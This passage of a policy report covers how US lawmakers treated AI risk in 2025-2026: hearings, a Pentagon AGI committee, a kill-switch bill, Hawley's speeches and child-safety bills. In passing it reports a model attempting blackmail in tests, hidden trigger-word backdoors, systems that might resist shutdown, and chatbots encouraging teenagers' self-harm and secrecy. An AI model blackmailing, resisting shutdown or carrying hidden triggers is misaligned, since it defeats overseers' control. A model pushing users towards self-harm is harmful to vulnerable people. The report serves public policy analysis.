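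Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, called the blackmail test disturbing and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark told him not to worry, because American companies looked for such behaviour and published what they found. That answer did not explain how anyone would fix the problem. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic had shown that a developer could hide such behaviour in a model until a trigger word activated it. He added that checking a single model for it would take one of the company's teams about a month. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

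Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, another Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". But he saw the danger mainly as a reason to hurry, and asked whether attention to safety would make the country lose the race. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had helped sell cars. Mahnken said too much attention to safety would "absolutely" slow the country down, and doubted that anyone in China was having a similar conversation.

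Clark's comparison works for faults that customers would notice and pay to avoid. It is less convincing for loss of control, because most of the people harmed would not be customers, and a company could profit from a dangerous system for some time before anything went wrong.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, began by saying that American innovators would win if the government would "just get out of the way". But he then said that AI systems would soon do their own research and development, in effect writing their own rules, and would sometimes solve problems in ways "that we can't control". He asked how the United States could use automated AI research while keeping China from doing the same. Clark replied that if a system occasionally tried blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor.

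Moran also asked what "red line" the Chinese must not cross. Beall put it at the point where an AGI-level system could control its own development and build its successors. Moran agreed "absolutely" and added that America had to win the race.

Moran had asked what China must not be allowed to do, but Beall described a point at which a system becomes dangerous whoever owns it. On Anthropic's evidence, American companies were likely to reach that point first. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) reported tests in which models wrote code to speed up the training of another AI model. The latest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, achieved a median speed-up of 8.5 per cent, compared with 200 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 400 per cent for an experienced human engineer.

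Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Ritchie Torres of New York wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, arguing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts wanted an international agreement, modelled on the Geneva Conventions, to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Ro Khanna of California asked about compulsory outside checks on high-risk systems, but Clark thought they would be premature until experts had agreed on the tests. Hawley and a Democratic colleague proposed mandatory testing that autumn.

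Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked most directly about loss of control. She asked whether any country, "including our own", could lose control of its systems and so create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers. That September, Clark answered questions from Moulton and from Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), but did not address Tokuda's.

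### One danger, two conclusions

Torres and Beall agreed that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but differed over whether the country that built it could control it. If it could, the worst outcome would be China building it first, and the United States should hurry. If nobody could control it, an American superintelligence might be as dangerous as a Chinese one, and the United States would not win by building it first.

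Beall and Clark each tried to combine the two views. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether the lack of a moratorium on state laws would hurt America in the race with China, Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow companies down, but that the ideal was preemption together with federal guardrails. He added that only the gap between the two countries mattered, not how fast either was moving. He said America could therefore take some care at home if it also slowed China, mainly by denying it advanced chips.

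This means the American lead gives developers time to work on safety, though perhaps not much. In the September answers, Clark estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily cut the lead from 18 months to six. If a safety problem took a year to solve, America would go from six months ahead to six months behind, unless chip controls lengthened the lead or China agreed to wait. Beall's plan therefore needs both the export controls and the dialogue. A member who accepts the controls but refuses any agreement has no plan for safety work that takes longer than the lead allows.

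Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the hearing the most AGI-serious discussion in the history of Congress. But the hearing is weak evidence of what the Republicans believed. None of them used the word "superintelligence". A question takes up only part of a member's five minutes and doesn't commit the member to a position, and someone with no fear of AI might still use a hearing about China to warn about Chinese AI.

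Dunn's question about Claude and Moran's about automated research are more revealing, because both concerned dangers that could arise in American systems and neither man had to raise them. The questions suggest that both men were familiar with the safety research. But they soon turned back to China, and neither said he would accept slower progress at home.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, later asked a broader question at a gathering of lawmakers where Beall also spoke. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min, Crane asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". His question applied whether or not China built the dangerous system, though asking it had no greater consequences for him than the June questions had for Dunn and Moran.

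### The Pentagon's steering committee

Five weeks after the hearing, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon (U.S. Congress, *S. 2604*, 2025). Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, became its first cosponsor in November (U.S. Congress, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*, 2025).

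In December, House and Senate negotiators put an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee into the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. Rounds's bill was probably the source, since it set the same deadline for creating the committee. Trump signed the act on 18 December, after an attempt to add preemption failed.

The law told the secretary of defence to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, four under secretaries and the department's chief digital and AI officer. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces its six duties:

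- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, and for reducing their risks;
- forecast which models and technologies could lead to AGI;
- assess where adversaries are heading, including any attempt to build AGI;
- analyse how advanced AI would affect military networks and future commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing it, with ethical and technical guardrails;
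- prepare defences against its use by adversaries.

The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary has to publish the report, apart from any classified annex. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

The section covers both views from the June hearing, but more of it concerns using AI and countering adversaries than losing control. It never uses the terms "superintelligence" or "loss of control", and it does not define AGI, as Lawfare noted. The committee is to assess whether people could override an AI system, which is the closest the section comes to addressing loss of control. The section also calls for guardrails that preserve human decision-making, but only "to the extent practical". Congress gave the committee no authority over private developers and no power to delay a system.

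The committee is hard to count as dissent from the administration. *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*, from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, lists it among the institute's goals for the act, under government efficiency and readiness. A vote for the act is not evidence of concern about AGI either, because Congress passes a defence act every year and this section was a tiny part of it. Rounds also wrote a separate bill on the subject, but a legislator could order a study of AGI and still want the Pentagon to have it first.

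Congress also made the committee easy to neglect by giving it no dedicated staff or money. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warned in *The NDAA* that busy officials might hand the work to subordinates and treat it as a formality. By 30 June 2026 the three could find no public sign that the Pentagon had created the committee on time or that it had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so both may have happened without public notice. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing on the department's plans for the committee. He suggested that it concentrate on competition with China.

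In a January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. His position applies the administration's argument about the race to the armed forces, which would accept some unreliability to stay ahead. That position is harder to defend for the systems the committee is meant to study, because more capable systems can cause more damage when they act in ways their operators did not intend.

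The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, the office of one committee member, has since become less open. Its redesigned website names only its two top officials, and spokespersons would not describe other senior positions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The office is now called the Super Intelligence Office because Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to call all AI "super intelligence". The new name does not mean that the office works on superintelligence in the usual sense.

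Some in Congress wanted the Pentagon to do more. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 proposed that the same office set up a team to monitor China's progress towards AGI, and also addressed protecting the most advanced models from theft by foreign states. Both proposals are mainly concerned with the possibility that a rival might obtain AGI.

### The Lieu–Moran kill-switch bill

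Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, later sponsored a 2026 bill aimed at American companies. It would require a "kill switch" in frontier models, the most advanced systems available, and give the Department of Homeland Security new authority to order a model shut down, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Both provisions directly address loss of control.

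The bill's kill switch would work best on a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, no federal order can retrieve every copy, and Beall had warned the June hearing that Chinese developers were already downloading American models. Officials would also have to notice the danger in time, and the switch would have to work on a system that might resist being turned off.

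Republican leaders saw little need for new powers. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The bill's shutdown power is unnecessary if existing law lets officials stop a dangerous model quickly, but if it doesn't, they might have to argue about their authority while the model is still running.

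Moran's sponsorship of the bill is better evidence of conviction than his questions in 2025. He had told the hearing that government should get out of the way, and he then sponsored federal control over American developers. But he has not had to vote for it against his party's leaders. In mid-September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect any AI solution to reach a vote during that work period. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

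## Josh Hawley's speech to national conservatives, September 2025

Most of the senators who opposed the moratorium said little about how they thought AI would affect the country. Josh Hawley described his view on 4 September 2025, in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. National conservatism is a right-wing intellectual movement that favours nation, religion and family over free-market liberalism. It has close ties to the administration, and Vance has attended its conferences several times. Later that day, Trump hosted two dozen technology leaders for dinner at the White House and sat next to Mark Zuckerberg, as Brad Littlejohn noted in WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*.

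### The argument

Hawley began with the Mesopotamian epic of Gilgamesh, whose hero finds a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent and goes home mortal. He drew the lesson that people are "creatures, not deities", and that their dignity is tied to their limits. He supported this religious premise with the Apostle Paul and the idea of a Creator. A nonreligious listener could agree that human limits matter, but would need a different reason.

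He then argued that the leaders of the AI industry want to escape those limits. He said that many of them were motivated not only by money but also by a quiet belief that AI would "reinvent human existence". He traced this belief to Julian Huxley, a British biologist and eugenicist who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Hawley described artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as steps toward a time when people give up their bodies and live for ever in the cloud.

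That is a factual claim about motives, and Hawley offered little evidence for it. He named no living executive who holds the belief. His main evidence was Huxley's remark that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", which he read as a plan for an elite to rule everyone else. Huxley supported eugenics, so the suspicion is reasonable. But in the same essay Huxley hoped that the species would transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Hawley said that Huxley did not mean such things and that his successors don't either, so nothing they say could count against his reading.

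The moral part of Hawley's argument was about what he called the common man. Farmers, builders and assembly-line workers earn their living with their bodies, so he thought that people who despise the body must also despise them. He argued that the American republic depends on the common man's worth and liberty, and concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

Hawley argued that liberty was already shrinking because every major product of the past twenty years had moved power from the public to technology companies. His examples were smartphones that addict children and social media platforms that record what people do and sell their attention. He said AI would give these companies more power and put millions out of work. Self-driving vehicles would replace 3.5 million truckers and an even larger number of other drivers "near instantly", he said, and robots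 would then take over much of manufacturing. He also predicted a caste system in which genetically modified people would use AI to rule the rest.

The caste system is the weakest step in Hawley's argument, because it depends on genetic engineering, a separate technology. He partly protected the rest of his case by saying that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". That version of the argument does not depend on executives' motives. AI could eliminate jobs and concentrate power even if everyone who built it rejected transhumanism, and a critic could make the same case without mentioning transhumanism.

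Hawley mentioned superintelligence only once. He feared that a small class would control AI very well and use it to control everyone else. He did not share Beall's fear that nobody could control it.

### What he proposed

Hawley's first proposal was to guarantee every American the right to pursue a vocation, which he defined as meaningful work that can support a family. He argued that a man without work is not free, and he cited the biblical account of God giving Adam and Eve work. He would let companies use AI to make workers more productive but not "simply to replace them", and he wanted to reserve most jobs for people. "Only humans ought to drive cars and trucks, for example," he said (Adams, 2025, *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*). He also wanted only humans to sign contracts, act as legal agents or advise on critical medical treatment.

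The line between helping and replacing workers would be hard to write into law. If software lets one paralegal do the work of two, a firm may use it to take on more cases or to employ fewer paralegals. Hawley also did not discuss how the rule on driving could affect safety. If self-driving trucks turned out to crash less often, reserving the job for people would lead to more deaths.

His second proposal concerned creative work and personal data. He said companies had trained their models on enough copyrighted material to fill the Library of Congress 22 times, and called this the largest copyright theft in history. He gave no source for that figure. Whether it was theft depends partly on fair use, an exception in copyright law that he did not mention. His argument rests on the moral premise that what people write and make online belongs to them and is even part of them; as he put it, "It's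 your work. It's you." He wanted Congress to create property rights in some kinds of data and let people sue companies that use it. He also wanted to repeal Section 230, a law that shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Third, he called for companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and for the government to inspect the most advanced AI systems to understand what companies planned to build and release. He said that protecting children should guide any rules, and suggested age checks for chatbots. Finally, he proposed leaving states free to regulate while Congress "gets its act together". He later introduced bills on chatbots, liability, job reporting and government testing.

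These proposals cover jobs, children and federal override, three of the four objections Republicans have raised to the administration's policy. Inspecting advanced systems might also help with loss of control, but Hawley did not give that as a reason.

### Geoffrey Miller and the other speakers

Nguyen's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, published in The Verge, reported that nearly half of the conference's panels were explicitly about technology. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) said that earlier conferences had discussed technology mainly in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute said in the opening speech that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative".

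Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, went much further than Hawley. On the panel "AI and the American Soul", he called AI developers traitors to their nation and apostates to the faith. Later that day he told Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He said people in the industry were mostly secular, liberal, globalist transhumanists who wanted mass unemployment and planned a form of communism based on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He added that they saw humanity as a "bootloader", a small program that starts a larger one, for superintelligence.

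Sankar, the industry's main representative at the conference, agreed that Silicon Valley's culture was broadly secular, and said it had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in artificial general intelligence. But he denied that AI had to lead to a transhumanist future, and described it as an American tool that could spread American values. Miller's claim about the industry's aims is harder to defend. Dario Amodei, the executive best known for predicting mass unemployment, presented such job losses as a harm that governments should prepare for.

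Nguyen wrote that Sankar was one of very few people at the conference with a favourable view of AI, and that by the end nobody seemed to agree with him. Bannon said in his closing remarks that AI might have tremendous benefits but nobody understood its dangers, and that he did not want Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people. The crowd burst into applause. Some speakers thought AI could do good if the government directed it properly, while others said developing it further would be civilizational suicide.

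Miller also warned of catastrophe, which Hawley did not. He called human extinction the most severe risk of superintelligence, asked for a worldwide halt to its development, and compared the contest with China to two countries racing off the same cliff. But he spent most of his talk on education, work, marriage and religion, because he had found that many people thought extinction too speculative or distant to worry about. His views are poor evidence of what Trump's supporters believe about AI because he already belonged to the AI safety community, as one participant pointed out in *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

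Another participant there predicted that most of the hostility would disappear if an AI company built a chatbot with conservative opinions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Action Plan, told Nguyen that social conservatives had trusted Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, but that Musk lost their goodwill when he added sexual companions to it. If Ball is right, a chatbot that shares conservatives' politics can still lose their support by offending their views on sex and the family.

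Michael Toscano challenged the administration's argument about China, saying the government was asking Americans to give up everything, including a happier future for their children, to win. He also urged conservatives to learn from labour unions, which have long experience with new technology. Hawley was already close to that position. In June 2026 he attacked AI companies in a speech at the closed national convention of the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

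### Earlier conservative writing on technology

Hawley distrusted elites before he became interested in AI. Hawley (2019), in *Senator Josh Hawley’s Speech at the National Conservatism Conference*, described a growing divide between cosmopolitan elites and the "great American middle". In his 2025 speech, he replaced the cosmopolitans with transhumanists.

Toscano, Littlejohn and three other writers had made the family argument in January 2025 in *A Future for the Family*, a statement of ten principles for technology policy published in First Things. They argued that companies, armies and bureaucracies had developed modern technology without regard to its effects on families. Hawley did not sign the statement, but the signatories included Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, as well as Yoram Hazony and Christopher DeMuth, who both helped lead the National Conservatism Conference.

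Several of Hawley's themes had already appeared in the statement, which opposes the pursuit of "radical life extension", says citizens should own their data, and favours technology that improves human skill over technology that replaces labour. The statement is milder than Hawley on automation. It proposes balancing the pace of change with investment in retraining and new jobs in the industries most affected, while Hawley wanted the law to reserve jobs for people. It mentions AI only once, in a list of sexual products that includes AI companions. Hawley applied its general programme on technology and the family to the AI industry.

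WORLD Opinions' *The family and technology* (2025) presented the statement as a change of direction. Earlier conservative campaigns had targeted unwholesome television in the 1980s, online pornography in the 2000s and, most recently, social media censorship. The new programme addressed how the government should direct technology as a whole. A companion essay, The New Atlantis' *Stop Hacking Humans*, distinguished technologies that heal people from those that "hack" them. It warned that the alliance of pro-family conservatives and technology optimists behind Trump's second term would have to choose between the two.

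Some on the populist right used stronger religious language than Hawley. Joe Allen told Salon, in *Summoning the demon* (2025), that Bannon had called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit. Transhumanists would agree that they start from different beliefs. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traced the movement to a humanism that bases morality on science and reason instead of revelation. This supports the religious conservatives' view that their disagreement with transhumanism is fundamental, but it does not show that AI companies are transhumanist.

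### How the forecast of job losses has held up

The "one CEO" whose forecast Hawley cited was Amodei, who told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) in May that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Bannon took up the same theme in the article. Hawley repeated the figure accurately but treated it as an industry admission, whereas Amodei offered it as a warning and suggested a tax of perhaps 3 per cent on AI companies' revenue to share out the gains. Amodei also had a commercial interest in the forecast, because his company sells AI and benefits when employers believe it can do their employees' work.

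By mid-2026 nothing like that had happened to unemployment, which stood at 4.2 per cent in June, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had warned again in June that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology.

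Independent research on recent graduates, who should be affected first if Amodei's forecast is right, is consistent with McCrory's account of unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young workers who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group in the summer of 2026. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job.

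Payroll records show more change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied millions of workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The November 2025 version put the gap at 16 per cent. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace human tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers.

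Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for workers' education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, a November 2026 report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would have produced, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. Its researchers likewise said that other causes, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom, might explain part of the shortfall.

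The payroll and household findings can both be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who hoped to write software but works in a shop has a job, so the household survey does not count that person as unemployed. The payroll study would still count one fewer young software developer. This matters for Hawley's argument that people need a vocation as well as an income, because unemployment figures do not count people who have a job but not the vocation they wanted.

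Hawley's general worry about entry-level office work therefore has some support, but the scale of Amodei's forecast so far does not. The five-year forecast runs until May 2030, and AI models are still improving quickly, so it could still come true. Hawley's claim about drivers was weaker from the start, because even a perfect self-driving truck could not replace millions of drivers "near instantly". Companies would first have to build, buy and license the vehicles.

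### Replies from the right

In *Luddite's lament*, a newsletter for people who favour faster economic growth, Pethokoukis (2025) accused Hawley of inconsistency. In 2019 Hawley had complained that American innovation had shrunk to smartphones and social media, and asked for a return to curing diseases and reaching the stars. Pethokoukis replied that the technology sector had since restored the country's ability to send people into space and helped end a pandemic with a vaccine, and that its AI models might now help with the rest of Hawley's list. The criticism is fair, since Hawley said almost nothing about AI's benefits in his speech. But his main complaint was about who gets the benefits, and faster progress would not settle that.

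The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia*, a more detailed reply from Hawley's own side of the movement, called transhumanism a fringe idea that Hawley needed as an enemy now that communism was gone. It argued that Trump's voters cared about immigration and "wokeness", and that automation would help them by reducing the demand for migrant labour. It said robots could pick fruit, and AI could do much of the programming now assigned to foreign workers on temporary visas. It also argued that limits on automation would help unions and let China pull ahead.

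The argument about migrants is strong for this audience because it starts from a goal that most national conservatives share. It works best for jobs that employers cannot fill locally, such as picking fruit, and less well for programming, a field where young people in the United States were already finding it harder to get hired. The magazine also conceded more than its title suggests, accepting Hawley's ideas on data security and child protection and saying that the country could have basic rules to prevent "something like Skynet" from taking over the world.

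Ball told Nguyen that conservatives could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if their real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". That describes Miller better than Hawley, because Miller wanted to stop superintelligence everywhere and treat its developers as evil, which leaves little to negotiate. Hawley's religious premises led him to propose laws that Congress could pass, amend or reject one at a time. Littlejohn similarly wrote that a person can denounce an ideology or a business model without denouncing the technology itself.

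### The 2026 restatement

Hawley (2026) restated his case in June in a Free Press essay, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*. He called AI a tool that is "not inherently a blessing or a curse". He did not use the word "transhumanism" or mention Huxley or the genetic caste system. Instead, he wrote about Festus, a Missouri town whose council approved a $6 billion data centre after hours of questions from residents about electricity bills and water. A few weeks later, voters removed every council member who was up for re-election.

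Hawley also softened his position on jobs. He no longer proposed reserving most jobs for humans, and instead asked the government to study the job market and fund help for workers to adapt. He admitted that automation in one field might create opportunities in another, but said this was little comfort to people whose skills had lost their value. He rejected universal basic income, arguing that paying a man to do nothing would make his problem worse.

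Hawley's essay warns of control by the companies, although its title sounds like a warning about loss of control. He wrote that the most dangerous place for AI was "your child's bedroom", ahead of the boardroom and the battlefield. For the larger danger, he cited the Christian writer C.S. Lewis's warning in *The Abolition of Man* that the conquest of nature would end with some people conquering others. Hawley wrote that this, "not job loss, is the final stake."

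Hawley has been more careful about the president. At a 2026 gala near the White House, with senior administration officials in the audience, he criticised the direction of AI and urged his party to protect workers. According to a report reproduced by American Compass, the conservative think tank that held the event, he avoided criticising Trump, but his remarks amounted to an implicit indictment of Vance's position on AI.

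## The Senate hearing on chatbots and the bills on harm to children and workers

Twelve days after his speech to the national conservatives, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on the harm that AI chatbots had done to children. Over the next seven weeks, he and Democratic colleagues introduced three bills, one each on chatbots for minors, lawsuits against AI companies and AI-related layoffs. Senators did not have to believe that superintelligence is possible to support these bills.

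### What the parents told senators

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism met on 16 September 2025. The official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), lists three Republicans (Hawley, Blackburn and Katie Britt of Alabama) and four Democrats as present. Hawley had invited Mark Zuckerberg to testify or send a representative, but no company appeared.

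A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her teenage son had downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, when Apple's store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months he had lost 20 pounds and begun harming himself. She later found that chatbots had encouraged the self-harm, drawn him into sexual conversations and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. By the time of the hearing he was living in a treatment centre. When she sued, the company forced the case into private arbitration, arguing that at 15 he had accepted terms that capped its liability at $100.

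Megan Garcia of Florida said her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of romantic and sexual role play with Character.AI chatbots. The company refused to show her his last messages, calling them trade secrets. Matthew Raine of California said his 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT first for homework and then as a confidant. When Adam wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to hide it. Raine said ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

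The saved conversations are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but not of what would have happened to each child without a chatbot. Nobody from the companies was there to dispute the parents' accounts. Raine acknowledged in his written testimony that ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, but complained that it then continued the conversation. He pointed out that ChatGPT refused to continue conversations on some political topics, so OpenAI could have made it refuse this one.

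Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, described tests with accounts posing as 14-year-olds. Even when the messages clearly referred to suicide, Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations. The group's polling found that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, while 37 per cent of parents knew that their children used AI. None of the witnesses estimated how often such use leads to serious harm. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said that research on the long-term effects had barely begun.

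### What both parties asked for

Most of the senators wanted to make companies legally responsible for their products. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat, recalled his long campaign against tobacco companies and said companies would change if Congress "put a price on this conduct". Hawley wanted to let victims take the companies before a jury. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, compared a chatbot to a car with defective brakes and said blaming parents was like blaming the driver. He and Blackburn also promoted their Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a duty of care towards children. The Senate had passed an earlier version 91 to 3, but the House had not passed it.

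Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether any witness wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and none did. She described the administration's approach by citing the president's top technology adviser, who had told another committee a week earlier that it was more important to teach young people where AI works and where it doesn't. Prinstein's association also favours teaching this, but he told her that the main problem was software designed to keep children engaged and make them believe it was human.

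Two days later Hawley demanded documents on chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, and the Judiciary Committee rewrote it before approving it in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains both versions. The original bill would have made every user of nearly any chatbot open an account and prove their age. The revised version requires this only for "AI companions", meaning chatbots that simulate a lasting personal or emotional relationship, for example by showing persistent affection or playing a fictional character.

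The bill applies to anyone who offers a chatbot to the public. It would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18 and make it a crime to offer any chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide, self-harm or violence. The maximum fine is $250,000 per offence, and the Attorney General could seek civil penalties of the same size for breaking the rules on age checks, companions and disclosure. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation, but the bill does not give families a right to sue. It leaves in place any state law that protects users at least as well.

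Suppose a company runs both a homework chatbot and a companion character, and a 15-year-old is using both when the act takes effect, 180 days after becoming law. The company must then do the following:

- **Freeze the companion account.** To reopen it, the user has to prove that they are an adult.
- **Use a real age check.** The company could accept an identity document, or age information that a bank, app store or phone system has taken from one. A typed birth date is not enough, and neither is sharing an internet address with a parent.
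- **Keep the 15-year-old out.** The bill has no exception for parents who give permission.
- **Protect the data.** The company may collect only what it needs for the check, must encrypt it in transit and cannot sell it.
- **Add notices to the homework chatbot.** This needs no age check. But it must disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, and it must repeat the second notice at regular intervals.

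If a teenager uses a parent's credit card to get into an AI companion, the company has probably still complied with the bill, as long as its age check was reasonable and it rechecks accounts from time to time. If the company skips the checks, the penalty depends on how a court counts violations, because the bill treats each violation separately but does not define what counts as one. If each child counted as one violation, a company that admitted 1,000 children could face up to $250 million in penalties.

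Adam Raine's case shows how hard it would be to apply the new definition. His parents thought ChatGPT was a study tool, and it answers questions on almost any subject, but it also told Adam that it was "still your friend". If a court decided that ChatGPT was not a companion, OpenAI would not have had to check his age, and only the notices and the criminal provisions would have applied.

### The AI LEAD Act

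Durbin and Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on 29 September. The bill would give families the right to sue. It treats AI systems as products, which would remove a defence Blumenthal mentioned at the hearing, that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability law.

The bill applies well beyond chatbots. It covers developers, meaning anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A developer is liable when its product causes harm, which includes injury, death, financial loss and severe emotional distress. The person suing must prove careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer is liable for such a defect even if it took every possible care. A business that uses someone else's system is liable if it substantially changes or deliberately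 misuses the system, or if the developer is bankrupt or out of the court's reach.

To win on careless design, Raine would normally have to show that OpenAI could have used a reasonable alternative, such as ending conversations about suicide, and that not using it caused Adam's death. The bill would make causation somewhat easier to prove by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of harm. It would also void terms of service that force users into arbitration or unreasonably limit liability, like those Character.AI used against Doe.

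Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue. Courts could award damages, and the federal Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, though the bill sets no amount. States could keep stronger protections.

The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors," so a developer could be liable for system behavior it did not intend. This comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything senators said at the hearing. But lawsuits come after the harm, so they can prevent it only through the threat of damages. That threat gives a company a reason to prevent harms it could be made to pay for, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

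### The layoff-reporting bill

Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the third bill on 5 November 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would cover federal agencies, publicly traded companies and any large private companies the Labor Department adds by regulation. Within 30 days after each quarter, they would have to report how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining because of AI, and how many vacant positions they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results.

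Senator Warner's office (2025) quoted Hawley citing the unemployment forecast from his September speech, but the case for the bill does not depend on that forecast. Payroll data suggest that AI's early effect has been on hiring, so the count of unfilled positions may be the most useful figure, though it would not include jobs that a company never created.

The bill's main weakness is that it sets no penalty for failing to report. Companies would also decide for themselves whether a layoff was "substantially due" to AI. A company might exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, or blame the economy to protect its reputation.

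Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) contrasted the bill with the administration's promotion of AI as the key to American competitiveness. The two conflict little, because the Action Plan also proposes to measure AI's effects on work, and the bill's reporting rule would not stop a company from automating.

### Free speech, privacy and innovation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the first GUARD Act would have forced companies to collect sensitive identity data even for ordinary tools such as search assistants. It also warned that the bill would shut out adults who could not prove their age and favour large companies over small developers. EFF accepted that the rewritten bill was narrower but still saw serious problems for privacy, online speech and parents' freedom to choose.

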